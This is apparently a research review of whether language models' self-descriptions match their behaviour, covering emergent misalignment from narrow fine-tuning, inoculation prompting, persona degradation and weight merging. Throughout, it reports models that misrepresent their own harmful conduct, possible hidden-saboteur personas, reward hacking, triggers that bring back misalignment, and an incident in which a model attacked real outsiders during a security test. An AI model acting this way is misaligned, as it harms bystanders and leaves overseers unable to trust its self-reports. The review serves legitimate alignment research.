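Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve chat models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, then set them tasks adapted from psychology experiments. One task measures risk-taking by having the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some bring rewards and others penalties. Another measures sycophancy by checking whether the model changes its answer to a moral dilemma when it sees the dilemma again with a contrary opinion from the user. The remaining tasks measure stereotyping and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The expected links between traits and behavior came from human studies, for instance that people with more self-control take fewer risks.

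Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, about the rate expected by chance. The largest models did better, with matches for 68% of GPT-4o's links and 82% of Qwen3 235B's, although only the second figure was clearly above chance.

These results are weaker evidence of incoherence than they seem. The figures for single models come from comparing 27 runs that differed only in the default system prompt, the temperature and chance. A coherent character would hardly vary between such runs, so there would be very little variation in behaviour for its self-reports to predict. Some of the behaviours are also only loosely related to the traits they were matched with. For example, an agreeable person might not change her mind about a moral dilemma because a stranger disagrees.

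Han and colleagues' other experiment avoids the lack of variation by telling the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply under all three versions of the instruction, but sycophancy, which should have changed with it, changed little and inconsistently. Telling the models to be self-controlled likewise raised self-reported self-control but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

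### A questionnaire written for language models

These results could still be due to using the Big Five, which psychologists developed for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested that explanation with a questionnaire about things chatbots do. It covers twelve tendencies that AI researchers had found to vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or agreeing too readily with users. For each tendency, he wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-worded, and five scenarios with a choice of four replies. One statement reads, "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The statements avoid feelings, absolutes such as "always", and wording that makes a behaviour sound like a fault, because models tend to reject such statements uniformly.

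Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each of the 300 items 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time. A factor analysis of the 240 rated statements produced five factors, which together use 100 of those statements. The factors from the first 15 runs closely matched those from the last 15, with a congruence of at least 0.957 on a scale where 1 means identical loadings. But both sets of runs come from the same 25 models, so the match doesn't show that other models would produce the same five factors. Most of the factor structure remained when Contreras left out any one developer's models, although the verbosity factor depended heavily on OpenAI's.

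Contreras also gave the models a standard Big Five questionnaire and concluded that his factors measure something different. None of the 25 correlations between his factors and the Big Five traits was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest, between boldness and extraversion, was 0.53. With 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.76, so boldness could still be strongly correlated with extraversion.

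To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each prompt from every model. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows how the scores correlated across the 25 models.

| Factor | A high score means that the model | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
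| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | keeps to the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The people and the judge models saw similar differences in behaviour, but the self-reports hardly tracked them. Guardedness is the most striking case. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The human ratings of guardedness were reliable enough that accurate self-reports could have correlated with them at nearly 0.8.

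Some of the gap between self-reports and behavior may come from how the two were matched. People rated every reply for every trait, so most ratings of guardedness came from prompts written for other traits, including a request for restaurant recommendations, where a guarded model has little to refuse. Keeping only the four prompts written for each factor didn't improve the average correlation, but there were too few of those ratings to be conclusive. For deference, every model averaged below 2 out of 5, which leaves little variation to correlate. The verbosity factor mainly measures unrequested extras rather than length. It correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies and at 0.35 with the number of offers to do more.

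The scenario items suggest another explanation. They covered the same twelve tendencies as the rated statements and were also self-reports, asking the model which reply it would be most likely to give. Yet the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The two kinds of self-report therefore matched each other about as poorly as they matched behaviour. Contreras acknowledges that rating scales may bring out a "survey-taking" persona, which would be a context-dependent character rather than a general gap between what models say and what they do.

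He also found that self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language models acting as judges, but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A tester who had used only the judge models would have concluded that the models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

Comparing different models could also make an accurate self-description look wrong. A model that rates its own caution at 4 out of 5 may lack information about how cautious the other 24 are, and two models may use the same scale differently. A safer test is to change one model's behaviour through fine-tuning and see whether its self-description changes too.

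### Six copies trained to do harm

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, compared self-assessments with behavior in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained copies on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can cause emergent misalignment, and then retrained them on correct versions of the same material. At each stage they asked the models whether they were, for example, harmless or harmful. The models chose a label, gave a number, used a rating scale, or answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a label. The combined self-assessment score, from 0 (well-behaved) to 1 (harmful), had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of the models' replies across 15 versions, which suggests that these models could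 report how training had changed them.

Weckauff and colleagues found a less orderly pattern in the six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B described at the beginning. They counted a reply as harmful if GPT-4o mini scored it above 3 on a five-point scale. For the choice between descriptions, they showed each copy 150 pairs and asked which system it resembled more in its values and typical behaviour. Another model had written the descriptions based on the kinds of reply the harm test produced. One of the harmful systems, for example, considers gender equality unnecessary. Each copy judged every pair ten times, with the descriptions in varying order.

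The financial, sports and medical copies nearly always chose the harmful system. Weckauff and colleagues call these "coherent-persona" models because their self-descriptions match their conduct. They call the insecure-code, security and legal copies "inverted-persona" models because these always chose the well-behaved system.

The harm rates count the worst of ten tries, so they may overstate the contradiction. The insecure-code copy's rate of 65% could come from harm in as few as 10% of its single answers, in which case it would have been right to say that it typically resembled the well-behaved system. This explanation is weak for the security copy, whose rate of 97% requires harm in at least 30% of single answers. The coherent-persona copies had ten-try rates of 87–93%, no higher than the security copy's, but they still chose the harmful system. How often a copy does harm therefore probably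 doesn't explain the whole split.

In another test, each copy saw one of its own replies next to an alternative and picked the one it would be more likely to write. The insecure-code copy picked its own reply 97% of the time when that reply was low-harm, but only 14% of the time when it was high-harm. The financial, sports and medical copies picked their own high-harm replies 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, and their own low-harm replies at or below the rate expected by chance.

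Weckauff and colleagues treat this test as separate evidence for the two kinds of persona. But it is more like the choice between descriptions than it seems, because the unmodified Qwen wrote each alternative to be the opposite of the copy's reply in harmfulness. A copy that always picked the more harmless text, without recognising anything, would claim all its low-harm replies and none of its high-harm ones. The insecure-code copy picked the more harmless text 97% and 86% of the time. This still shows that its favourable self-image extends from short descriptions to whole replies, but measuring recognition would require alternatives as harmful as the originals.

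On the self-assessment scale from 0 to 1, the original Qwen scored 0.04 and the three inverted-persona copies scored between 0.28 and 0.41. All three copies had moved towards calling themselves harmful but remained on the well-behaved side. When the only options are two opposing descriptions, scores like these produce a unanimous answer. The result is therefore closer to the one for GPT-4.1 than the contrast between the two papers suggests. In Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment, copies trained on false trivia averaged 0.62, but those trained on insecure code averaged only 0.36, so a forced choice might have made the insecure-code copies look inverted too.

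Weckauff and colleagues repeated their main tests on Llama 3.1 70B and found the same division. The copies trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the harmful system in 95%, 81% and 76% of cases. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the well-behaved one in 99%, 90% and 86%. The second group was also less likely to claim its harmful replies as its own, though the differences were smaller than for Qwen.

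It is still unclear which feature of the training data causes the split. Weckauff and colleagues describe it as a difference between domains, but it also matches where the datasets came from. The financial, sports and medical examples all come from one earlier paper, and the other three sets come from two others. The length, tone or openness of the bad advice could therefore matter more than its subject. A tester could have the same people write all six sets in one format, then train several copies of the model on each set with different random seeds, since Weckauff and colleagues used only one seed.

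### A leftover self-image, a liar or a script

One explanation for the inverted-persona copies is that they are blends, with harmful habits from fine-tuning and a self-image still largely that of the original Assistant. Weckauff and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that some training data strengthens the traits behind harmful conduct without much affecting those behind self-description. The partial shift in self-assessment fits this explanation well, because a blend should have intermediate traits.

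They also looked for support inside the network. They found a direction for harmful behaviour by subtracting the average internal activity during harmless replies from the average during harmful ones. They found a direction for self-assessment in the same way, using answers on either side of the scale's midpoint. The near right angle between the two, mentioned earlier, also appeared in the three copies whose self-descriptions matched their conduct, so it can't explain the mismatch in the other three. It is also not very surprising, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and these two came from very different tasks. A comparison between copies is more useful. The direction for harmful behaviour in the medical copy was fairly similar to those in the legal and security copies (cosines of 0.70–0.72, where 1 means the same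 direction), yet these copies described themselves in opposite ways.

The behaviour could also belong to one coherent character who lies, though two results count against this explanation. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's code would hardly announce it, so training on insecure code might well select a saboteur who hides its intentions. The persona selection model should then predict the mismatch. But bad medical advice also deceives the person who relies on it, and the medical copy readily chose the harmful description. A competent liar would also have kept its self-assessment near the original 0.04.

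Or the character might be sincere but deluded. A person who honestly believes that terrible legal advice is sound will describe herself as helpful. But she should also recognise the advice as hers, and the inverted-persona copies tended to disown their harmful replies. This reading therefore requires the character to be mistaken about what it says as well as about whether what it says is good, which is hard to distinguish from a leftover self-image.

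The remaining possibility is that self-description is a script. Post-training may teach the network to say that the Assistant is helpful and harmless whenever a user asks, with little connection to the rest of its behaviour. Self-descriptions can change separately from behaviour. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their trivia copies on correct answers, the average self-assessment returned more than four fifths of the way to its original level, while harmfulness returned less than half of the way. When Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen to claim consciousness before giving it the bad financial, medical or sports advice, self-assessed misalignment rose and harmful conduct hardly changed. But a completely fixed script would not have shifted after training on legal advice, or given way after training on medical advice. It is also not obvious how a copy could use a memorised answer to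 decide which of two long replies to claim as its own.

These readings make different predictions for experiments that would be cheap to run:

| Test | Leftover self-image | Liar | Deluded character | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the copy its harmful replies, then ask it to describe itself | Less favourable description | Denials or excuses | Defends the replies | No change |
| Suggest that the user wants a harmful assistant | Little change | Admits the harm | Little change | No change |
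| Ask for a self-description just before a question that usually brings harm | Less harm | Perhaps less harm | No change | No change |
| Have it grade the replies as another system's work | Accurate grades | Accurate grades | Lenient grades | Accurate grades |

The best way to expose a model that lies about its conduct is to suggest that the user wants a harmful assistant, because only a lying model has a reason to change its answer to suit the audience. The suggestion might also bring out a new character that really is harmful, so the tester should also try it on the original model, which has no harmful conduct to report. If both models report harmful conduct equally often, the reports aren't evidence of earlier lying.

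The existing data from the grading test don't help much. All six copies graded harmful replies too leniently and harmless ones too severely, whether the replies were their own or those of other copies. Warped standards could explain this, but a grader that was unsure and guessed near the middle of the scale would make the same errors. The inverted-persona copies did no worse than the others, so the data don't support the idea that they alone are deluded.

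For now, a leftover self-image seems the most likely explanation, because it accounts for both the partial shift in self-assessment and the disowned replies without further assumptions. A script that training can partly overwrite would explain them almost as well. Asking for a self-description just before a harmful question is the experiment most likely to distinguish the two, since a self-image that belongs to the character should have some effect on what it does next.

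### Judging an action and taking it

A leading model that nobody deliberately trained to do harm can also say one thing and do another. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute [AISI], 2026) describes a security test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation. They increased the evidence that the target was a real outsider, then either let the model carry on or asked it about the attack separately. As the evidence grew, the model said more often that attacking would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in circumstances where the models said that attacking would cause harm.

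This test compares statement and behaviour much more closely than any questionnaire does, because the model had the same information in both cases and was asked about the very action it was about to take. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training for good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they had no access to the training details that could confirm this. If they are right, the Assistant would be what this report calls a context-dependent character, since it is scrupulous when answering direct questions but reckless during long, difficult tasks.

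But a direct question also draws attention to the harm. In many of the runs in which models attacked, their reasoning never mentioned harm to real people, and Mythos 5 often convinced itself on weak evidence that the target was simulated. A single character absorbed in a task could make the same mistakes, as people do. Asking the question partway through the task, then letting the model continue, would help distinguish a character who had merely overlooked the harm from one whose scruples apply only in conversation. The first should stop once it has acknowledged the harm, while the second should give the right answer and attack anyway. A model that stopped might still have done so because it suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think such suspicion partly explains why the newest Claude model they compared did better than its predecessors.

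## Testing whether fine-tuning selects another character or degrades them all

There are two main hypotheses about a model that turns erratic after narrow harmful training. On the selection hypothesis, training shifts weight from the helpful Assistant to a darker character and leaves the network's other characters as they were. Most explanations for the inverted-persona copies assume that the network can still play a character properly and that only the character has changed. On the degradation hypothesis, the network loses some of its ability to keep characters distinct and stable. Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, and they point out that both changes could happen in the same model.

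The hypotheses' predictions differ most clearly for characters unrelated to the fine-tuning. Asked to answer as a Himalayan tour guide, the model should give roughly the same answers as before if fine-tuning selects another character, but cruder answers that vary from one try to the next if it degrades them all.

### Asking openly for the harmful output

The best evidence for selection comes from changing the training prompts while keeping the harmful replies. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the discoverers of emergent misalignment trained one model to write insecure code for users who had asked for ordinary code, and another to write the same code for users who had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security course. Only the first became broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to how praising a child for bullying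 teaches the child to bully, but praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. In the earlier example, one piece of unrequested insecure code raised the saboteur's weight from 5% to about 72%. If the user asks for insecure code and both characters would supply it 95% of the time, the saboteur's weight stays at 5%.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed this control into a technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. GPT-4.1 trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every prompt still learned to write insecure code, but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. The instruction has to describe the behaviour, as a similarly worded one that mentioned only that users often ask for code did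 not help.

The same instruction worked on a dataset of odd tastes, in which the Assistant says, for example, that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. These replies are harmless, but fine-tuning on them without the instruction also caused some misalignment. That is easier to explain if the network infers a perverse character than if harmful content damages it.

However, the technique also works on traits that have little to do with character. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), used replies that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for the unwanted brevity, the model later showed almost none of it but kept most of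 the playfulness.

Tan and colleagues suggest that if an instruction already produces a trait, training has less to change. This is compatible with selection, but it would also be true of a network with separate traits and no characters. It is compatible with the degradation hypothesis too, since a network that has less to learn may suffer less damage. A tester could settle this by checking whether a model trained on openly requested insecure code can still play other characters well.

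Fine-tuning also can't be selecting one evil character that takes over everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the training prompts in the original model's internal activity. After harmful training, models gave more harmful replies to the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across twelve combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told four original models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to 0.69.

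The pattern is probably less tidy than these figures suggest, because Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation. Still, the results count against a complete switch to an evil character. They don't rule out a dark character that appears more readily in some situations than others, which the persona selection model allows.

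### A hundred characters and thirty moral statements

Costa and Vicente tested for degradation in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and a control copy on secure code. The originals and the copies then played 100 characters, including a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. Each character rated 30 statements from a moral questionnaire, such as the claim that all children need to learn respect for authority, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Costa and Vicente collected each rating in a separate call, which they repeated ten times.

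They summarised the ratings with two measures. Let μ be a character's mean rating of a statement over the ten repetitions, and σ the standard deviation of those ratings.

- Susceptibility (S) is the standard deviation of μ across the characters, averaged over the statements. It is high when the characters disagree with one another.
- Robustness (R) is 1 divided by the average σ over all characters and statements. It is high when each character repeats its own answers closely.

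In the copies trained on insecure code, susceptibility rose by 70% on average across the four model families, and robustness fell by 75%. But robustness also fell by 60% in the copies trained on secure code. Answers also moved towards the ends of the scale. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which also answered a Big Five questionnaire in the same 100 roles.

| GPT-4o | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
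|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest or highest rating, moral statements | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Lowest or highest rating, Big Five | 30% | 27% | 60% |
| Change in susceptibility, Big Five | – | +1% | +88% |
| Change in robustness, Big Five | – | −57% | −77% |
| Moral ratings that differed by four or more points on repetition, out of 3,000 character–statement pairs | 0 | 2 | 109 |

The size of the changes between repetitions helps separate jitter from a changed answer. If a tour guide's opinion falls between "moderately agree" and "strongly agree", repeated ratings will alternate between 4 and 5 although the opinion is stable. A jump from 5 to 1 suggests that the answer has changed. Among the pairs whose ratings varied, 29–33% varied by two points or more in the secure-code copies, compared with 49–74% in the insecure-code copies, depending on the model.

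This contrast is not fully independent of the other results. A model that has stopped using the middle of the scale can only make large jumps, so a slight hesitation that once produced answers of 2 and 3 may now produce 0 and 5. Counting how often a character switches between agreement and disagreement would be a better test, because it would count a change from 2 to 3 but not one from 5 to 3.

Large jumps in the ratings could also come from a mixture of two stable characters, with some calls producing the tour guide and others a dark character. A tester can't distinguish this from degradation using separate calls, so they should ask for all 30 ratings in one response and check whether the ratings are consistent with one another.

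### What the secure-code control takes away

Without the control, Costa and Vicente would have attributed the whole loss of robustness to harmful training. Because R is a reciprocal, a 60% fall means that the scatter in a character's answers has grown to 2.5 times its original size, and a 75% fall means four times. Roughly half of the added scatter therefore also appears after training on harmless code. Insecure code nevertheless caused an extra loss of between 11 and 26 percentage points in every family.

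The rise in susceptibility fits poorly with collapse, because characters that had merged would disagree less with one another. Costa and Vicente attribute the rise to the extreme ratings, which push the characters' averages apart. The difference between characters relative to the scatter within each one, S × R, is a better measure of whether they remain distinct. GPT-4o's figures on the Big Five questionnaire imply that this product fell by 57% after both insecure code (1.88 × 0.23 = 0.43) and secure code (1.01 × 0.43 = 0.43). On this measure, harmful training made the characters no harder to tell apart than benign training did.

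Costa and Vicente's low sampling temperature, 0.1, may also exaggerate the loss of robustness. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a character gives a statement a 4 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40%. At 0.1, it gives a 4 about 98% of the time. If training changes the split at a temperature of 1 to 52% and 48%, the character gives a 4 only 69% of the time at 0.1, and robustness on that statement falls by 72%. A tester should repeat the measurement at a temperature of 1, or read the probabilities directly.

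The move towards extreme ratings is the clearest effect of harmful training. GPT-4o's control copy didn't show this move on the Big Five questionnaire, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain it there. But the effect may not be specific to characters, since the model could have become cruder at using any rating scale.

Costa and Vicente checked for a general loss of ability. None of the four insecure-code models lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy on 228 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They also gave GPT-4o shuffled tables that matched letters to the numbers 0 to 5 and asked which number was next to a given letter. All three versions answered correctly 300 times out of 300. These checks show that the model can still recall facts and return a requested number, but neither requires a graded judgement. A tester could ask the model to rate how heavy various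 objects are, with no character in the prompt. If those ratings also moved to 0 and 5, the damage would not be specific to characters.

The pattern extends to other harmful data, but not to every model. When Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, robustness fell by 38–47%, compared with 26% after good medical advice. They excluded another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which was reasonable because it answered most ordinary questions with code after training on either secure or insecure code. But its robustness fell by about 35% in both cases.

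### Whether a darker character could give the same answers

Costa and Vicente also tested whether the models fine-tuned on insecure code answered like a villain, as would be expected if fine-tuning had selected such a character. They asked the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 to play eight villains, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. The villains gave low ratings to statements about care and fairness. The fine-tuned models, answering without an assigned character, still rated care and fairness highly, and they rated other values, such as authority, higher than the original models did. None of the villains showed this pattern of ratings.

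Unlike a saboteur, however, these villains had no reason to hide their views. The copy that Weckauff and colleagues trained on insecure code was also one of the inverted personas. A fairer comparison would have the original model play a villain posing as a helpful assistant.

A darker Assistant might also play its assigned roles badly. The prompts told the model that it was role-playing the tour guide, so under the character picture the Assistant may still be playing the guide, and a careless or malicious Assistant could do so crudely. A tester could avoid this problem by putting the statements into an interview with the tour guide and having the model continue the transcript.

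Costa and Vicente's remaining evidence comes from inside Qwen3. They gave each version 1,000 short character descriptions and recorded its internal activity at the end of each one. They then calculated the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one of its main directions. If ten directions share the variance equally, the ratio is 10. If one direction carries nearly all of it, the ratio is close to 1. Moving every character by the same amount in a dark direction would leave the ratio unchanged, so a fall is evidence that something else has happened.

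In the final layer, the insecure-code copy's ratio was 10.5% below the original's, a decline about 7 percentage points larger than the secure-code copy's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two copies differed by only about half a point. The final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next word, so the decline there may mean only that the model starts its replies in more similar ways. Each condition also had only one training run, and another run might not give the same result. The finding fits degradation, but a selection effect that moved some characters further than others could produce it too.

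### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

The method of fine-tuning can matter as much as the data. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. Low-rank fine-tuning keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them, and a number called the rank limits how complex that correction can be. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, July 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B with the same insecure code. Of the chat model's replies to unrelated questions, 3.4% were misaligned after low-rank fine-tuning and 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

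Drake and Eberstadt also found a misalignment direction by comparing average activity during aligned and misaligned replies. The cosine between this direction and the model's movement was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning moved the model slightly in the opposite direction. Misaligned replies fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is a version of selection. They argue that a small correction has little capacity to encode a new skill, so the easiest way to produce insecure code is to strengthen a misaligned persona that the network already contains, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill.

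Two of Drake and Eberstadt's results limit this explanation. Full fine-tuning moved the model against the misalignment direction about as much on secure code as on insecure code, so the movement isn't a response to harmful data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice also still made about 22% of replies misaligned. They suggest that such advice is so close to general misalignment that learning it leads directly to misalignment, but they describe their measure of closeness as weak. They studied one model family, and several of their results come from a single training run.

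Their measurements are stronger evidence against a third hypothesis, that fine-tuning simply wears away the model's earlier post-training. All four fine-tuned copies of the chat model moved back towards the pre-trained model by a similar amount, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code and with either method, but only the copy that had low-rank training on insecure code became noticeably misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports evidence against this hypothesis. Versions of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after training on incorrect answers as the ordinary versions did, so losing safety training can't be the main cause of misalignment in the versions that never had it.

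Drake and Eberstadt also repeated the requested-harm control with low-rank training. Misaligned replies fell from 4.75% to none. But the share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from 28% to 10%, so the improvement may be partly because the model learned less of the narrow habit.

Nobody seems to have given Costa and Vicente's questionnaire to Drake and Eberstadt's models. The fully fine-tuned copy learned to write some insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. If its tour guide character is as unstable as the low-rank copy's, instability is a side effect of fine-tuning and doesn't explain the misalignment.

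### Good in chat, bad in agentic tasks

A model can also look erratic because it reliably plays different characters in different settings. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was graded and had become broadly misaligned as a result. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task instead of only answering questions.

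Safety training may have changed the character who chats and left the character who works largely as it was. But a single, mildly dishonest character might also pass the chat tests and fail the agentic ones, because the two kinds of test involve different tasks and an agent has more opportunities to do harm. To rule this out, a tester has to vary the setting while holding the question fixed.

Dubiński and colleagues did this with GPT-4o after training it on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. On eight standard questions, such as what it would wish for, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, the rate for the same questions rose to 22.3%. The misalignment was broad and went beyond bad code.

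They also retested the requested-harm control. GPT-4.1 models trained on openly requested insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but their average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1% when the prompt presented a question as material for a class, as in training. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, at least, openly requesting the insecure code had confined some of the misalignment to certain prompts instead of preventing it.

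One possible reason, based on Bayes' rule, is that the request removes the evidence against the Assistant only if both characters would comply equally often. If the saboteur complied 96% of the time and the careful programmer 95%, about 280 examples would make them equally likely, and the dataset contains thousands. Training doesn't follow the rule this exactly, but a slight difference could still add up.

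Other triggers are harder to explain as evidence about a character. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The models rarely called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but often did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Because this instruction forbids such characters, it is poor evidence that one is speaking. The network seems to have responded to the words the two instructions shared.

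A full test would put the same questions, word for word, into at least four settings:

- plain chat
- a format that resembles the training data
- an equally odd but unrelated format, such as a recipe card
- the middle of an agentic task

The tester should run all four on the harmful copy, a benign control and the original model, with perhaps 100 samples of each question. The recipe card tests whether any strange format is enough to produce harmful answers, and the original model tests whether a format produces them without the fine-tuning.

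Adding a few meaningless endings to the plain questions is also useful. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to eight questions, and the average harm score of the replies, on a scale from 0 to 100, varied by 51 to 74 points across the endings, depending on the model. Some of that range is chance, because each average came from only 30 replies. But if nonsense changes the answers as much as the Python template does, the template has not revealed a separate character.

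Finally, the tester should repeat the 100-character questionnaire with plain prompts and with prompts that look like code. If the harmful copy's characters are as stable as the control's in both settings, and only the Assistant's conduct changes, a context-dependent character is the better explanation. If they are less stable in both, the result supports degradation. If they become unstable only when the prompt looks like code, the damage depends on context, and neither hypothesis is adequate alone.

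## Testing models made by merging or interpolating weights

A tester can average the parameters of two fine-tuned models, one gruff and one kind. The merged model should answer as one or the other if characters are separate, or with traits of intermediate strength if a model has only traits. Most published papers on merging report average scores, which can change smoothly in either case, so the tester needs a different measure.

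### Averages and task vectors

The simplest way to merge models is to average their parameters. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one pre-trained model many times for the same task, varying settings such as the learning rate (roughly, how far each training step moves the parameters). They then averaged the parameters of the fine-tuned models to make what they called a soup. One soup of image classifiers reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, compared with 90.78% for the best single model. On four text-classification tasks, the gains were at most 1.4 points.

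Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, extended the idea to models trained for different purposes. They subtract the original parameters from the fine-tuned ones, which gives a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original.

They then multiply the vector by a scale λ and add it to a model. A scale of 0.5 moves the original model halfway to the fine-tuned one, a scale of 2 moves it twice the distance to the fine-tuned one, and a negative scale moves it in the opposite direction. Adding two task vectors at a scale of 0.5 each is the same as averaging the weights of the two fine-tuned models.

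Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then computed the task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. Subtracting it from the original model lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%.

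Adding vectors also worked well for separate skills. Models built by adding two image-recognition vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are usually nearly at right angles to each other, and suggest that this is why they interfere so little. Combining two opposed characters is harder, because they need different answers to the same questions.

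### When two updates conflict

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a method for updates that pull a parameter in opposite directions. It has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes, typically the top 20%, and setting the others to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes and adopt the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, and add the result to the original model.

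Suppose that training for character A raised a parameter by 0.003 and training for character B lowered it by 0.001. A plain average raises it by 0.001. TIES raises it by the full 0.003, because it discards B's smaller, opposing change. This helps to preserve skills, but it makes TIES a poor way to build a character halfway between A and B. Where their updates conflict, the merged model takes some changes from A and others from B, depending on which is larger, instead of blending them.

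*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, which reduces conflicts by deleting parameter changes at random. It sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, a change of 0.001 becomes either 0 or 0.01, and its average is still 0.001. Two vectors treated this way both keep their change to a given parameter only 1% of the time, so they seldom conflict. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on performance. The method depends on the changes being small, typically within 0.002, and it failed on models whose parameters had moved by about 0.03 during further pre-training. Since the deletions are random, a tester who uses DARE should merge several times and check that the character doesn't depend on which changes were deleted.

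Low-rank fine-tuning introduces another trap. It stores its correction as a product of two small matrices, BA, and a tester might average the Bs and the As separately before multiplying them. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that this gives a different model from averaging the products. With equal weights, it yields

¼ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

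Each model's own correction keeps a quarter of its strength instead of half, and the last two terms match nothing either model learned. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which merges low-rank models to suit a persona's preferences, averages the matrices separately unless it states otherwise. That may be fine for its purpose, but odd behaviour in such a merge could come from the cross terms rather than from the characters.

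### Why the models need a common start

A parameter has no fixed meaning across networks, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. Two networks trained separately may therefore store the same skill in different places, and averaging their weights combines unrelated numbers. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) interpolated between two small language models that had the same architecture but were pre-trained separately, and every interpolated model failed at basic language tasks.

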